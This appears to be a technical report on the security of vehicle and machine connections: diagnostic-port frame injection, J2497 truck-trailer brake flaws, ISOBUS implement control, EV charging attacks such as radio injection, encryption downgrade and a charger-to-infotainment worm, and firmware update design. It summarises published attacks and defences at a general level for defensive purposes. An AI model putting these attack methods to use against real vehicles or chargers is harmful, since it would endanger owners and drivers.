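An intruder can also do harm by preventing a mechanic from diagnosing a fault. A CAN frame usually carries eight bytes, so a 17-character vehicle identification number needs at least three frames. Transport rules govern how the sender splits a long message and how the receiver reassembles it. In *The Vehicle May Be Sick*, Baek, Jeong and Kim (2026) identified eight ways to abuse those rules with false frames.

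They tried all eight on one car, a 2021 Hyundai Elantra, with two diagnostic tools. Three produced abnormal results. The other five had no effect, possibly because the car's software ignored the extra frames. The experiment assumed that the intruder could already send messages on the CAN network, for example through a vulnerable adapter.

Some of the false results looked normal. The G-Scan3, a professional tool from a Hyundai affiliate, displayed zero faults when it had failed to receive the fault list. In a test for fuel-vapor leaks, it reported a leak when it had received no valid result. The interference also disrupted the coding that adapts a control unit to a particular car, which could stop a mechanic from replacing a faulty part. Some readings took up to six times as long as usual.

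This could make a takeover harder to undo, though it isn't a takeover itself. Someone has to notice the problem, identify the altered unit and install clean firmware, and all three are usually done through the diagnostic connection. If the tool shows an error, the mechanic knows to try something else, such as removing the unit. If it shows a false zero, the mechanic may put the car back on the road. Baek and colleagues think the same interference could disrupt firmware updates, but they didn't test this.

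Technicians usually unplug a truck's logger to free the port for their own tester. Jepson and colleagues point out that this may hide a fault that the logger itself is causing. The truck would behave normally in the workshop and go wrong again once the driver plugged the logger back in.

Authenticating the contents of a message wouldn't necessarily help here, because the false frames interfere with how the car assembles messages. Baek and colleagues propose that receivers discard out-of-sequence frames instead of abandoning the whole message, and queue new messages instead of letting them interrupt one in progress. A simpler improvement would be for the tool to display "no answer" when it receives none.

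### What UN Regulation 155 requires

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new types of vehicle in countries that apply it. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe issued it in 2021, and it has been mandatory in some countries since 2024. Pełechaty and Konieczny list three threats from the regulation that concern vehicle diagnostics: malicious diagnostic messages, devices plugged into the diagnostic port that help an attacker, and unauthorized changes to diagnostic data.

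The corresponding protections are broad. A vehicle must verify that the messages it receives are authentic and intact, its external interfaces must have security controls, and access controls must protect its data and code. The regulation doesn't require certificates instead of a shared secret, and manufacturers are supposed to make that choice based on their own risk analysis. The regulation applies to the approval of vehicles, so it doesn't directly require the seller of a $30 adapter to add a password.

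Manufacturers must also be able to detect and respond to attacks. Yekta and colleagues propose that vehicles record refused requests, sensitive operations and messages that arrive by an unexpected route. A central team would compare these records with other information, such as maintenance plans. New firmware is probably routine during a booked service, but the team should call the owner if it is installed while the vehicle is on a highway.

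A vehicle can't send everything it records, and ordinary repairs also produce failed requests. The proposal therefore sets a threshold for each type of request before an alert goes out. In theory, it covers almost all of the 53 attack techniques in an earlier catalogue, but that doesn't show whether it would catch them in a real fleet without overwhelming the team with false alarms.

### Who may unlock a vehicle for repair

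Manufacturers have reasonable security grounds for locking the port. An open port could let anyone disable a brake or install altered firmware, and Pełechaty and Konieczny warn that unapproved engine tuning or substandard repairs can make a vehicle unsafe. But a lock also gives manufacturers commercial power. *Diagnostic Communication and Visual System based on Vehicle UDS Protocol* (2022) describes the unlocking step as a way for manufacturers to restrict independent users and limit sensitive functions to designated tools.

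Of the two tools used on the Elantra, the cheaper one could read fault codes and monitor sensors, but it couldn't authenticate itself to the car's security gateway. The G-Scan3 could, which allowed it to test actuators, calibrate sensors and code new parts. A garage with only the cheaper tool might find the fault but be unable to finish the repair.

Truck fleets, which often maintain their own vehicles, have a similar complaint. Gardiner and Ohr favor certificates because they are more secure, but caution that certificates could reduce fleets' control over their own trucks. They advise fleets to look for systems that work offline and, ideally, let the fleet decide which devices to authorize without a special request to the manufacturer. Offline operation matters when a truck breaks down outside phone coverage.

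Limited credentials could address much of what concerns both sides. The AUTOSAR specification allows a control unit to accept a certificate only for a particular vehicle identification number or version. A manufacturer could use this to let a garage test the brakes and register new parts on one customer's truck, without letting the garage replace the engine firmware or unlock any other truck. Security concerns justify this kind of restriction much better than they justify limiting access to the manufacturer's own dealers. In its guidance, NHTSA also rejects security as an excuse for limiting repair.

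A fleet that issues its own credentials, though, has to protect the key that signs them. Gardiner and Ohr describe ransomware as a present danger to trucking companies, and an intruder who obtained the signing key from an office computer could authorize a device for every truck the fleet controls.

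## Trailers and farm implements: machines built to command each other

A trailer stays connected to its truck for the whole journey, unlike a tester, which the mechanic unplugs after the repair. In North America, the truck and trailer exchange messages over the power wires between them without checking who sent each message. On a farm, a baler can control the speed of the tractor that pulls it, but only after the two machines have checked each other's certificates. Both connections have to work between machines from different companies, often the first time anyone couples them.

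### A warning lamp that needed a data link

Trailers have antilock brakes (ABS), which keep the wheels from locking in a hard stop. Gardiner (2022), in *Remote Writing Trailer Air Brakes with RF*, traces the link between truck and trailer to a US brake rule that took effect in 2001. The rule requires a truck's wiring to be able to carry a signal that lights a lamp in the cab when the trailer's ABS fails.

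The industry met the rule without adding a wire. Under the J2497 standard, also known as PLC4TRUCKS, the trailer's brake controller adds a small, rapidly changing signal to the 12-volt power line that already connects the two vehicles. A receiver in the truck separates the signal from the steady voltage and decodes the message.

Switching a lamp on and off takes little more than two messages. But J2497 carries data in both directions, and it reuses the message format of an older truck network, which included diagnostic messages. Brake suppliers built diagnostic functions into their trailer controllers, including tests that open and close the brake valves. These functions are useful in a workshop, but the brake rule never required them.

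### What the 2022 advisory found

*Trailer Power Line Communications (PLC) J2497*, published in 2022 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), reported that trailer brake controllers had no authentication or authorization for their diagnostic functions, so they would act on a recorded message if someone resent it. It also reported that J2497 receivers could pick up radio signals as if they had arrived by wire.

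The second flaw undermined the protection that the cable seemed to give, because a long run of wiring can also work as an antenna and pick up signals that don't come from the coupled truck. An earlier CISA advisory, *Trailer Power Line Communications*, had warned of the opposite effect, reporting that researchers could read the signals reliably from six feet away and sometimes from eight. CISA rated that flaw, which exposed information, at 4.3 on a severity scale from 0 to 10.

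The missing authentication scored 6.1 and the radio flaw 9.3. The 6.1 is for an attacker with physical access to the vehicle, while the 9.3 is for one who is only nearby. The 9.3 also includes effects beyond the flawed part. Neither score is the probability of a crash. The trucking association NMFTA, whose researchers found the flaws with the security company Assured Information Security, noted that the 9.3 left out possible safety effects on the truck and trailer.

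According to CISA, a nearby attacker could run diagnostic functions in the trailer or light the ABS fault lamp in the truck. Gardiner told the news site SecurityWeek that the most common trailer controllers could not apply the brakes. However, SecurityWeek's *Tractor-Trailer Brake Controllers Vulnerable to Remote Hacker Attacks* reports that repeated commands could drain the compressed air the brakes depend on, which could affect whether the vehicle can move. An attacker would then have real control over an actuator, though much less than if they could drive or steer the truck.

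In its disclosure letter, NMFTA (2022) reported that equipment from all three trailer ABS suppliers was affected. Tankers and combinations of three trailers were more susceptible to radio signals than the other types tested. The association expected the same of flatbed trailers but had none to test. It had not examined the firmware of any brake controller, so it could not tell whether worse effects were possible. CISA knew of no public exploit for these flaws.

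### Removing what the lamp does not need

CISA advised manufacturers to drop everything from J2497 except the lamp message. It said new trailers should move their diagnostics to a newer network, and new trucks should ignore all other J2497 messages and help protect the older trailers they pull. Trailers last 15 to 30 years, so one built in 2022 could still be in use in 2052. For existing equipment, the options included filters that pass only the lamp message and electrical parts that reduce the radio pickup.

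Even with a lamp-only link, a false message could light the lamp and persuade a driver to pull over. NMFTA knew of no way to prevent this while keeping old and new vehicles compatible. It judged that the driver would almost certainly stop somewhere safe, which makes this a much smaller problem than an outsider operating the valves.

In January 2025, CISA reported a flaw in RSSPlus 2M trailer controllers built by the German supplier ZF from 2008 to at least 2023. These controllers did lock their workshop functions behind a challenge-and-response check, but the challenges were predictable. Someone nearby, or an intruder who had taken over a tracking device on the trailer, might get past the check and reduce the controller's performance or erase its software. CISA said the vehicle would remain in a safe state, and scored the flaw 5.4 on one version of the severity scale and 5.9 on a newer one.

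NMFTA had worked with the manufacturer for 18 months by then, according to the trade-press article *NMFTA sounds alarm on trailer security*. ZF recommended the newer certificate-based unlocking service, properly random challenges and more modern protocols between truck and trailer. This advice is mostly for new designs, and the advisory lists no firmware update for controllers already on the road.

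### When trailer messages reached the truck's own brakes

In 2022, NMFTA thought it highly unlikely that the radio flaw could affect safety, and other industry experts agreed. NMFTA changed its view after a recall of the Bendix EC80, a brake controller that runs the ABS and stability functions of some Volvo, International and Paccar trucks. In late 2024, Bendix found that the controller could crash while processing J2497 signals. It linked the problem to electrical noise and weak signals, particularly in trucks with several trailers. NMFTA's *Bendix EC80 Recall Safety and Security Implications* called this the first confirmed case that NMFTA knew of in which J2497 reception affected safety.

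Gardiner (2026), in *S12X Patch Diffing with QBinDiff*, compared firmware from before and after the recall of the EC80, a truck brake controller. The old version processed many messages besides the trailer's lamp messages, which security researchers had generally assumed were the only ones it handled. Some of the code for these other messages had memory errors that a suitable message could trigger without authentication.

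Gardiner's team tested the old firmware in two trucks from different manufacturers on a closed track, at less than ten miles an hour. The controller stopped sending data each time, and in hard-braking tests the ABS no longer worked. One truck, but not the other, also lost its speedometer, steering assistance and gear shifting. Someone had to disconnect the battery to restore the crashed controller. The test signals came from equipment in the cab instead of by radio, so the tests did not show whether signals sent from outside a moving truck would have the same effect.

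A fleet's safety staff told NMFTA that a truck that lost its ABS might stop suddenly or fail to stop at all. NMFTA considered a failure to stop very unlikely, because heavy-vehicle ABS should fail in a way that leaves ordinary braking available.

The result on the track was disruption, but on a laboratory bench Gardiner also made the old firmware run outside code, which amounts to taking over the controller. The paper does not demonstrate control of a truck's brakes by this method, so the bench result is weaker evidence for control of a truck's movement than for control of its software.

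Bendix fixed the problem largely by removing the code for all trailer messages except lamp and ABS events, much as CISA had advised two years earlier. The 2026 edition of J2497 goes slightly further and recommends that trucks receive only the lamp messages. The update does not appear to add any protection for older trailers.

Gardiner estimated that the recall covered 450,000 controllers and that about 310,000 had the new firmware by the time of the paper, leaving roughly 140,000 without it. Bendix issued the update as a safety repair, and the flaws have no separate entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, so a fleet manager might not realize that the update also closes security holes. But Gardiner notes that people in the industry believe owners act on safety recalls sooner than on security patches, so the safety label may have sped up installation.

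### A baler that sets the tractor's speed

Farm machines have their own network standard, ISO 11783, which the industry markets as ISOBUS. It lets a tractor from one company work with a plough, baler or other implement from another. *ISO FastLane* (Oksanen, 2026) dates the start of the standard to 1991. The network runs on CAN, which does not itself check who sent a message.

The missing check mattered less in Class 1 and Class 2 systems, where the implement mainly received data or instructions from the tractor. In Class 3, which became Tractor Implement Management (TIM), the implement commands the tractor.

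*WAP* (2021), a paper on safety checks between connected machines, gives the example of a round baler. The baler sets the tractor's speed and acceleration as the tractor follows a row of cut straw. When the bale reaches the chosen size, the tractor slows to a stop and the baler ejects the bale. A sensor at the front can measure the row ahead to help adjust speed and steering. Without TIM, the driver would have to watch the bale and stop the tractor at the right moment, hundreds of times a day.

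An implement may be able to control the tractor's ground speed, steering and hydraulic valves, as well as the hitch that raises and lowers the implement and the rotating shaft that powers it. Future Farming's *Growing number of brands get AEF TIM certification* also lists starting, stopping and choosing between forward and reverse. A certified baler can therefore have far more control over a tractor than J2497 was meant to give a trailer over a truck.

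Implements have this authority because they can have information the tractor lacks. *EcoTIM* (Hefele and Oksanen, 2026) proposes using TIM to save fuel in tillage. Fuel use per hectare is proportional to the force needed to pull the implement divided by the tractor's efficiency, and both change with speed. If driving a little slower cut the force by 10% and the efficiency by 4%, fuel use per hectare would fall to 0.90 ÷ 0.96, or about 94%, of what it was. In this design, the tractor reports its efficiency ten times a second, and the implement calculates the best speed and requests it.

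Neither manufacturer has to reveal how its machine works, which makes the idea practical across brands. But without those details, the tractor can't repeat the calculation to see whether the requested speed makes sense. It can check who sent the request and whether the speed falls within set limits. Hefele and Oksanen, who have tested the concept only in simulation, let the operator choose a minimum and maximum speed.

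### From certificate to moving tractor

The Agricultural Industry Electronics Foundation (AEF), an association of manufacturers, runs the certificate system. It presented certificates at TIM's launch in 2019 as the only way to make such control work between any two brands. AEF's *Tractor Implement Management (TIM)* describes how a product gets its certificate and what happens when a farmer couples two machines:

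1. **Approval.** A laboratory tests the product with a temporary development certificate. A second round of certification covers the final software and the production certificate.
2. **First connection.** The tractor and the baler check that each other's certificates are valid, then exchange a shared key.
3. **Each later start.** The machines check the key again. If the check fails, the farmer can't use TIM.
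4. **Use.** Once the check succeeds, the farmer can let the baler control the tractor.

The certificate also limits what the implement may request, because it lists the product's TIM functions. AEF signs it, so a manufacturer can't later add steering to the list on its own. According to AEF's *What's new?*, a machine should ignore any listed function that isn't part of the TIM version the two machines are using. An older tractor can therefore work with a newer baler without interpreting functions its designers never planned for.

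The farmer's consent is a separate step from the certificate check. The tractor may be able to verify that the baler is an approved product, but it can't detect whether anyone is standing behind the machine, so someone in the cab has to decide that it is safe to start.

AEF's public description covers how TIM starts in much more detail than how it returns control to the driver. Other ISOBUS functions offer a partial model for that return. Oksanen describes devices that send a status message every second or two, and a set shutdown procedure for when the messages stop. A similar rule could handle a baler whose cable has come loose, but not a faulty baler that keeps sending valid messages with a dangerous speed in them. For that, the driver needs a control in the tractor that overrides the baler whatever it sends.

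### An approved product with altered software

AEF's test shows that a product met the standard with the software it had at the time, not what software a baler is running years later. If someone altered the baler's program but left its certificate and keys in place, it could still pass the tractor's check, just as an infected charging dock can still prove its identity. Secure boot could detect the change, but whether the baler has it depends on the manufacturer. AEF says manufacturers alone are responsible for the safety of their products.

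Old machines and poor phone coverage make this harder. In *The Cybersecurity and Operational Resiliency Challenges in Agriculture*, a white paper from the security company NCC Group, Riashy (2026) puts the working life of most farm machines at 20 to 40 years and notes that many never receive a firmware update. Fields often have no phone signal. The tractor and baler can still check each other's certificates there, but a tractor that was always offline might keep accepting a certificate that AEF had withdrawn.

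The protection also covers only TIM. The tractor broadcasts ordinary ISOBUS messages too, such as its speed or hitch position, and CAN alone gives an implement no way to confirm that the tractor sent them. AEF has published a separate guideline on security for farm electronics. ISO 24882, a standard for security over a farm machine's whole life, was still a draft in March 2026.

Published security work on farm machinery has mostly covered broader risks. Riashy, drawing on years of experience with vehicle and farm-machine makers, lists TIM's certificates among the industry's safeguards. *Investigating The Implications of Cyberattacks Against Precision Agricultural Equipment* uses real-world data to estimate the damage from a hypothetical attack on a CAN-based fertilizer applicator. The paper does not test whether an outsider could defeat TIM's authentication, or what a certified implement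 with altered software could make a tractor do.

TIM is clearly the better design on paper, since J2497 has no check at all. TIM's clean public record is weaker evidence in its favor, because flaws can take years to come to light. J2497 had been in use for about 20 years before NMFTA confirmed the radio flaw on real trailers, and Bendix had released the affected EC80 controllers more than four years before the recall. No outside group appears to have published comparable tests of TIM.

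## Charging connections between vehicles and chargers

Electric cars and fast chargers, like tractors and balers, often come from different companies and have to work together the first time someone connects them. The car requests a current, sometimes several hundred amps, and the charger supplies it. The newest charging standard requires the car and charger to check each other's certificates first, much as TIM does between tractors and implements. Most public chargers still run sessions without this check.

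### A charging session from plug to stop

The Combined Charging System (CCS) is the most widely used system for direct-current fast charging. *DCeption* (Szakály, Martinovic and colleagues, 2026) describes how a CCS charging session works.

When a driver plugs in, the car and charger detect each other without exchanging messages. The charger sends a thousand voltage pulses a second down one wire, and the car lowers their voltage by connecting a resistor. The charger can also vary the length of each pulse. Pulses that fill 5% of the time mean that the car should switch to a data link.

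The data link sends rapid electrical signals through the charging cable, as J2497 does between a truck and its trailer. These signals can leak into neighboring cables, so a car at a station with six chargers may get replies from several of them. To find the charger on its own cable, the car sends test signals, each charger reports how strongly it received them, and the car pairs with the one that reports the strongest signal. That charger then sends the car an unencrypted key to a private network, so anyone who can pick up the signals can copy the key.

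The car next broadcasts a request for the charger's network address and states whether it wants an encrypted connection. The charger replies with its address and the type of connection it can offer. If both support encryption, they use Transport Layer Security (TLS), which also protects websites. TLS hides messages from outsiders, reveals any tampering and lets at least one side prove its identity with a certificate.

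The two machines then agree on a version of the charging protocol and a payment method, and exchange their upper limits for voltage, current and power. During charging, the car repeatedly requests a current. The charger adjusts its output to match and reports the voltage and current it is delivering. At 400 volts, for example, a request for 125 amps comes to 50 kilowatts. The car lowers its request as the battery fills, then ends the session. The simple voltage signal from the start of the session remains available throughout and shows whether charging is allowed.

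### How much protection each standard requires

The three versions of the protocol differ mainly in their use of TLS:

| Standard | Encryption | Who proves their identity |
|---|---|---|
| DIN 70121 | None | Nobody |
| ISO 15118-2 | Optional, except for automatic payment | The charger, if the session uses TLS |
| ISO 15118-20 | Required | The charger and the car |

DIN 70121 is the oldest of these standards and still the most common. *HotWire* (2026), a paper on its weaknesses, cites measurements in which about 88% of public charging stations did not use TLS.

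TLS has spread slowly even though it has been part of the ISO standard since 2014. Szakály and colleagues point out that cars, unlike web browsers, have no common list of certificate authorities to trust. A car receives the certificates it needs only when its owner joins an automatic payment network, and it can then use TLS only with chargers in that network. At other chargers, it has to charge without encryption. Chargers still accept unencrypted sessions because refusing them would turn away most customers.

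Even with TLS, a car can't tell which charger it has reached. The robot looking for dock 12 can compare that name with the one on the certificate, but a car at an unfamiliar service station doesn't know what name to expect. Löw, Hutzelmann and colleagues (2025), in *Charge It to My Neighbor*, conclude that someone who extracted the certificate and private key from one charger could impersonate any other, even one from another company or in another country. All chargers are therefore only as secure as the worst-protected one. The researchers used this weakness to demonstrate billing fraud, not takeover.

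### A device that pairs in the charger's place

The pairing step relies on the strongest signal coming from the right charger. Engineers at the Southwest Research Institute (SwRI), a research organization in Texas, found that a hostile device could report a false signal measurement, and the car would then pair with that device.

The team first modeled the attack with simulators, then repeated it between real vehicles and charging stations using a device connected to a wire in the charging cable. SwRI (2025) reports that this gave the engineers full control of the communication channel, so they could manipulate or halt charging. They also made the attack work without a direct connection, but only in a benchtop simulation. The attack did not put new software in the car or charger, or affect how the car drives.

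CISA's advisory *ICSA-25-303-01*, published on October 30, 2025, names the ISO 15118-2 standard itself as the affected product, since any manufacturer that followed the standard would have built in the flaw. It rates the flaw's severity at 8.3 out of 10. CISA considered wireless attacks possible from very close by, but not over the internet, and knew of no attacks that had exploited the flaw.

There was no patch to install. The advisory repeats ISO's recommendation to use TLS for all communication, as ISO 15118-20 requires. SwRI says only that TLS limits the possible effects. A false measurement could still lead a car to pair with the wrong device, but without an acceptable certificate the device should get no further than pairing, and the car would not charge.

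Maggie Shipman of SwRI has since said in *CAUTION* that the flaw reflects a general lack of cybersecurity maturity in how companies are deploying charging equipment.

### Changing the current by radio

SwRI's main test needed a device wired into the cable, which a driver might notice. Researchers at the University of Oxford and armasuisse, the Swiss defense procurement agency, wanted to know whether someone could do the same from beside the car without touching anything. Charging cables leak and pick up radio signals. Earlier researchers had used this to interrupt charging, but nobody had used it to change the messages in a real session.

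For *DCeption*, researchers built radio equipment that could read and send charging messages. In the laboratory, it communicated reliably from 1.5 meters from the cable. The researchers tested it on two car models, an electronic stand-in for a car, and four chargers from unrelated manufacturers. They reliably took control of the messages with all four chargers.

Timing mattered because the researchers couldn't cut the cable, so the real charger could still answer the car. They examined 2,750 exchanges recorded at real charging stations to measure how quickly chargers reply. Their equipment answered a car's request for the charger's address in 16.1 milliseconds on average, fast enough to beat 85% of chargers the first time a car connected to them. Further techniques removed most of the need for speed.

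#### Removing the encryption

The researchers also turned off encryption between two devices that both supported it. Cars and chargers have to accept older models of each other that can't use TLS, so an intruder between them can make each look like an old model to the other. Both then agree to an unencrypted session.

The test used a commercial charger with its factory settings. The car was the electronic stand-in, which the team had set to prefer TLS but accept a session without it, because neither of the two real cars supported TLS. The experiment is good evidence about current chargers but weaker evidence about future cars, whose makers could set them to refuse unencrypted sessions.

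#### False readings and unwanted current

In the tests on power, the researchers first changed only the charger's reports to the car. The altered reports gave values as high as 1,330 volts and 1,330 amps, far beyond what either car's battery could safely take. Both cars kept charging normally, which suggests that they relied on their own sensors. However, one car's dashboard showed a charging power above 900 kilowatts while the car was receiving about 40. The false values had passed through the charging controller into the car's other systems, but they affected only the display.

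The team then changed the cars' requests. When they lowered the requested current, the charger supplied less and charging slowed down. Neither car could recognize this as an attack, because a weak charger or a busy power supply would have the same effect.

Raising the current was more dangerous. The researchers waited until one car was nearly full and requesting 64 amps, then replaced its requests with the maximum. The charger delivered 124 amps. The car immediately cut its request to half an amp, and 12 seconds later to zero, but neither request reached the charger. The session ended after 17 seconds. The researchers think the car either disconnected its battery with an internal switch or used the simple voltage signal to stop the charger, neither of which depends on the data link.

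The amount of energy was small. At about 400 volts, 124 amps for 17 seconds is roughly 0.23 kilowatt-hours:

400 × 124 × 17 ÷ 3,600,000 ≈ 0.23

The test charger could supply at most 50 kilowatts, the car's rated power, which the researchers thought limited the danger. A 400-kilowatt charger would deliver about 1.9 kilowatt-hours in the same time, and they warn that this could cause unforeseeable damage to an almost full battery. They did not test this, and a car designed for such chargers might react faster.

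DCeption took control of charging and, through it, physically affected the battery. The researchers did not replace software in the cars or chargers, and did not affect steering, brakes or motors.

#### A key sent through the pulses

In November 2025, the researchers reported their findings to CharIN, the industry association behind CCS. They published before a fix existed because they thought one would take longer than any reasonable waiting period, but they kept their code private.

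Offering stronger encryption as an option would not help, since an intruder could again pretend that one side didn't support it. Requiring encryption would help, but many older cars could then no longer charge. Szakály and colleagues think such a change could take a decade.

They propose sending the network key through the voltage pulses instead, because these don't leak as radio signals. Existing cars treat any pulse that lasts 3% to 7% of its cycle as the standard 5%, so a charger could use 4% for a 0 and 6% for a 1. New cars could read the key from these pulses without affecting how old cars charge. At a thousand pulses a second, sending a 128-bit key would take 0.128 seconds, or slightly longer with error-detection data.

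This proposal addresses the problem of old equipment, and some existing cars and chargers might need only a software update to use it. But it assumes that nobody has tampered with the cable. A wired device like the one SwRI built might also be able to read or change the pulses, so the proposal would complement certificates without replacing them.

Simpler measures could reduce the harm in the meantime. The researchers want chargers to raise the current slowly so the car has time to react. They also want cars to end a session when the charger's readings don't match their own. Future equipment could also avoid the leak. The Megawatt Charging System, a related design for high-power uses, sends its data through twisted-pair Ethernet cable instead of the power-line signals first planned.

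### When the plug leads to an administrator login

Some charging connections carry no data messages. Older home charging with alternating current uses only the voltage pulses, and the simplest contacts carry only power. A hostile device on such a connection can still do harm. *Physical-Layer Signal Injection Attacks on EV Charging Ports* (2025) describes a small device inserted into the connector that sends false electrical signals. It lists failed charging, chargers that lock themselves and damaged equipment as consequences. False signals on a simple pin can cause this disruption, but they don't by themselves let anyone log in to a computer or replace its software.

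A CCS connector carries an ordinary network connection, and the charger's computer may run programs besides the charging software that accept network connections. Unless the designers have limited those programs to connections from the operator's side, a device plugged into the connector can reach them too.

The Dutch charging laboratory ElaadNL tested chargers from several manufacturers. According to its *Test report Cyber security issues AC and DC charging stations*, around half of them exposed internal services through the cable, and some exposed a web page for changing their settings. An exposed service may still require a good password, but a car has no need to reach it.

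Lionel Saposnik of SaiFlow, a charging-network security company, found that the XCharge C6 fast charger accepted administrator logins through its charging connector. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-9039* (2026), the public record of the flaw, the charger also accepted a default administrator password. A hostile device connected in place of a car could therefore gain full administrative access.

SaiFlow's research reached the charger's software, which neither SwRI nor the DCeption team had done. Antipov (2026), in *Подключил тачку — отдал root*, a Russian news report on the research, lists what an intruder with administrator access might do, including changing charging settings, installing a hidden way back in, stealing the charger's certificates and interfering with the protections for cooling and power limits. The report does not describe an attack on a car that was charging.

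XCharge confirmed that it had deployed an update to all affected chargers, and the public record lists versions from before May 22, 2026 as vulnerable. SaiFlow advised manufacturers to give every charger its own password and to keep administrative services off the vehicle connection. SaiFlow expects similar mistakes in other brands. Tropic Square, which has a commercial interest because it sells security chips, agrees that the problem is industry-wide. ElaadNL's results support this view better because they come from tests of several brands.

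Another manufacturer had already had a similar problem. Löw and colleagues write that in 2024, researchers found that a connected vehicle could reach the settings panel of fast chargers from Alpitronic, Europe's largest supplier of fast chargers. At a hacking contest in January 2026, a team from the German security company Fuzzware.io took over an Alpitronic HYC50 through its charging connector. According to SecurityWeek, the organizer called this the first public exploit of a "supercharger". This attack and the XCharge case show that an attacker can take over a fast charger through its plug, at least on particular models and software versions.

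### The worm that crossed four brands

Later that year, Fuzzware.io connected several takeovers into a chain. In August 2026, Tobias Scharnowski and Kristian Covic presented it at Black Hat USA, a security conference. iTnews' *Researchers chain Tesla charger bug into a four-vendor EV worm* (2026) describes the route:

1. A device plugged into a Tesla Universal Wall Connector, a charger for homes and other buildings, took over the charger through its cable.
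2. The charger took over an Alpine infotainment unit, the screen and stereo in a car's dashboard, by Wi-Fi.
3. The infotainment unit took over two more chargers, an Autel MaxiCharger and a ChargePoint Home Flex, by Bluetooth.

After the first connection, the worm spread without human input. It moved between two kinds of machine made by four companies, so it did not depend on one manufacturer's mistake.

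Only the step into the Tesla charger used the charging cable. The other steps used ordinary wireless links and could in principle have happened without a charging session. The demonstration is therefore strong evidence that chargers and car electronics can infect each other, but weak evidence that a charger can infect a car through the plug.

The wire that carries the Tesla charger's voltage pulses also carries messages, even though the charger looks simpler than a CCS fast charger. Antipov (2026) explains in *Зарядил Tesla — заразил весь город* that these messages include the same kind of diagnostic requests a mechanic's tester sends to a car. A buyer can't tell from the outside whether a connector carries only power or also leads to a service interface.

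The flaw was in the part of the firmware that checks update signatures to keep out outside software. The researchers found it by running the firmware on an ordinary computer, where they could try more than a thousand inputs a second, instead of one every several seconds on the charger itself. They also got past the charger's secure boot, so their software survived a restart and blocked later updates that an owner might have used to remove it.

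Tesla confirmed the flaw and said it had patched it in late 2025 and sent the fix to its chargers, months before the presentation. Another team had attacked the same model through the same connection in 2025. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Tesla Wall Connector Firmware Downgrade Vulnerability* (2025) records that Tesla fixed a separate flaw that allowed rollback, the reinstallation of older firmware with known weaknesses. To reach the Alpine, Autel and ChargePoint products, the worm used flaws already listed in public catalogues, so a unit with up-to-date firmware might not have been vulnerable.

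The researchers ran the chain on equipment from Pwn2Own Automotive, the timed hacking contest where Fuzzware.io had taken over the Alpitronic charger. In separate attacks on the other two brands of charger, the team ran its own code on the Autel model and manipulated the charging signal, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (2026). It also exploited a ChargePoint Home Flex in a category that involved the charging connector, according to Zero Day Initiative's results from the next day. These results show that control of a charger's software can extend to the charging process.

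Antipov's headline, which translates as "Charged a Tesla, infected the whole city", greatly overstates the experiment's results. Scharnowski told the audience that the team had not shown how common vulnerable versions were, or that the worm could spread "across arbitrary vehicles or chargers". The team also had not shown anything close to destabilizing the power grid. A real outbreak would need enough vulnerable machines within radio range of each other, and cars parked next to them for long enough.

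The worm took over charger software and an infotainment unit, but it did not command a car's motor, steering or brakes. Whether an infected infotainment unit could do so depends on the car. It could on the sedans that Checkoway and colleagues studied in 2011, but on a car with an effective gateway, the intruder would need to find another flaw.

### The missing evidence from charger to car

Despite the 2011 warning that a compromised charger might reach any car connected to it, researchers have still tested this less than attacks from cars on chargers. Part of the reason is that public chargers are easier to access. Szakály and colleagues note that anyone can connect equipment to one, whereas cars normally keep their charging ports locked.

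Some security companies have begun to examine the car's side of the connection. Mori and David (2025), of the French company Quarkslab, presented a compromised charger as a possible way to infect vehicles through the charging protocol. PlaxidityX's *How Your EV Charging Port Can Be Used to Steal Your Car* says that the port connects directly to the control unit that handles charging, and calls attacks through the port underexplored. PlaxidityX sells vehicle security products, and its warning about what an intruder could reach from that control unit applies only if the intruder compromises the unit first.

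An intruder who compromised the charging controller would still have to reach the units that move the car. Carmakers also generally design electric cars so they can't drive off while plugged in. To affect the car on the road, a hostile charger would have to make a change that lasts after unplugging, such as altering the car's firmware.

### Robot docks, swappable batteries and drone stations

None of these studies tested a robot's charging dock, a swappable battery or a station where a drone lands to recharge, so they don't demonstrate a takeover through any of them. For these systems, the studies only suggest questions to ask about the design.

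The risk from a robot dock depends mostly on whether its contacts carry data. If they carry only power, a hostile dock could withhold current or damage the battery, but it couldn't send messages to the robot's computer through them. Spot's dock has an Ethernet connection, so the charger studies are more relevant to it. A robot designer could repeat XCharge's mistake by leaving an administrator service open on the dock connection. Spot's credential checks are the right kind of protection against this.

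Robot makers have an advantage over the car industry. CCS has to connect cars and chargers from many companies, including old ones that can't encrypt anything. When the same company makes the robot and the dock, it can require certificates for every session from the first day. It can also give each robot a list of its own docks, so that a certificate from one warehouse doesn't work in another. The advantage shrinks if customers start to expect docks to serve several brands of robot.

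Swappable batteries raise a different problem because they move from machine to machine. Many packs contain a small computer that monitors the cells and can disconnect them, and some exchange data with the machine they power. A pack that only reports its charge and temperature needs much less access to the machine than one that can also deliver settings or firmware. The machine should check those reports against its own sensors where it can, as the two cars in the DCeption tests appear to have done with the charger's readings.

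A drone charging station may also collect video, pass on the next flight plan and install updates, often with nobody nearby. In that case, the station's authority over flight plans and software may matter much more than the charging contacts. If the radio link works before the drone lands, an intruder could also try to reach the drone without touching the station.

For all three, interrupting the power can be dangerous even without a takeover. A drone falls if its battery switch opens in flight, whereas a car that stops charging stays parked. The DCeption test ended safely because the car could stop the current without relying on the data link, but a drone in flight needs a safeguard that keeps the power on.

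## Firmware updates: how a repair channel can replace a machine's software

A charging station that can cut a drone's power affects the drone only while the two are connected. If the station can also install firmware, its influence lasts after takeoff because the drone is running software the station supplied. Machines accept new firmware through charging cables, diagnostic ports and radio links, and anyone who controls such a link can attempt a takeover by sending the machine their own software. Whether the attempt works depends on how the machine checks what it receives.

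### The steps of a sound update

Suppose a robot runs release 7 of its software and the manufacturer publishes release 8. The new release arrives as an image, a file containing the complete software for one computer. A careful design handles it in this order:

1. The robot downloads the image and stops if the file is larger than announced. Without a limit, a hostile server could fill the robot's storage until it failed.
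2. It checks the manufacturer's signature. Without this check, it would install software from anyone who could reach the update channel.
3. It checks that the image fits this model of hardware. Genuine software for a different motor might apply the wrong current or not start at all.
4. It refuses any release older than 7. Otherwise an intruder could use a rollback to bring back a flaw that the manufacturer had fixed.
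5. It writes release 8 to a spare slot, a second storage area, and leaves release 7 alone. With only one slot, a dead battery halfway through would leave the robot without complete software.
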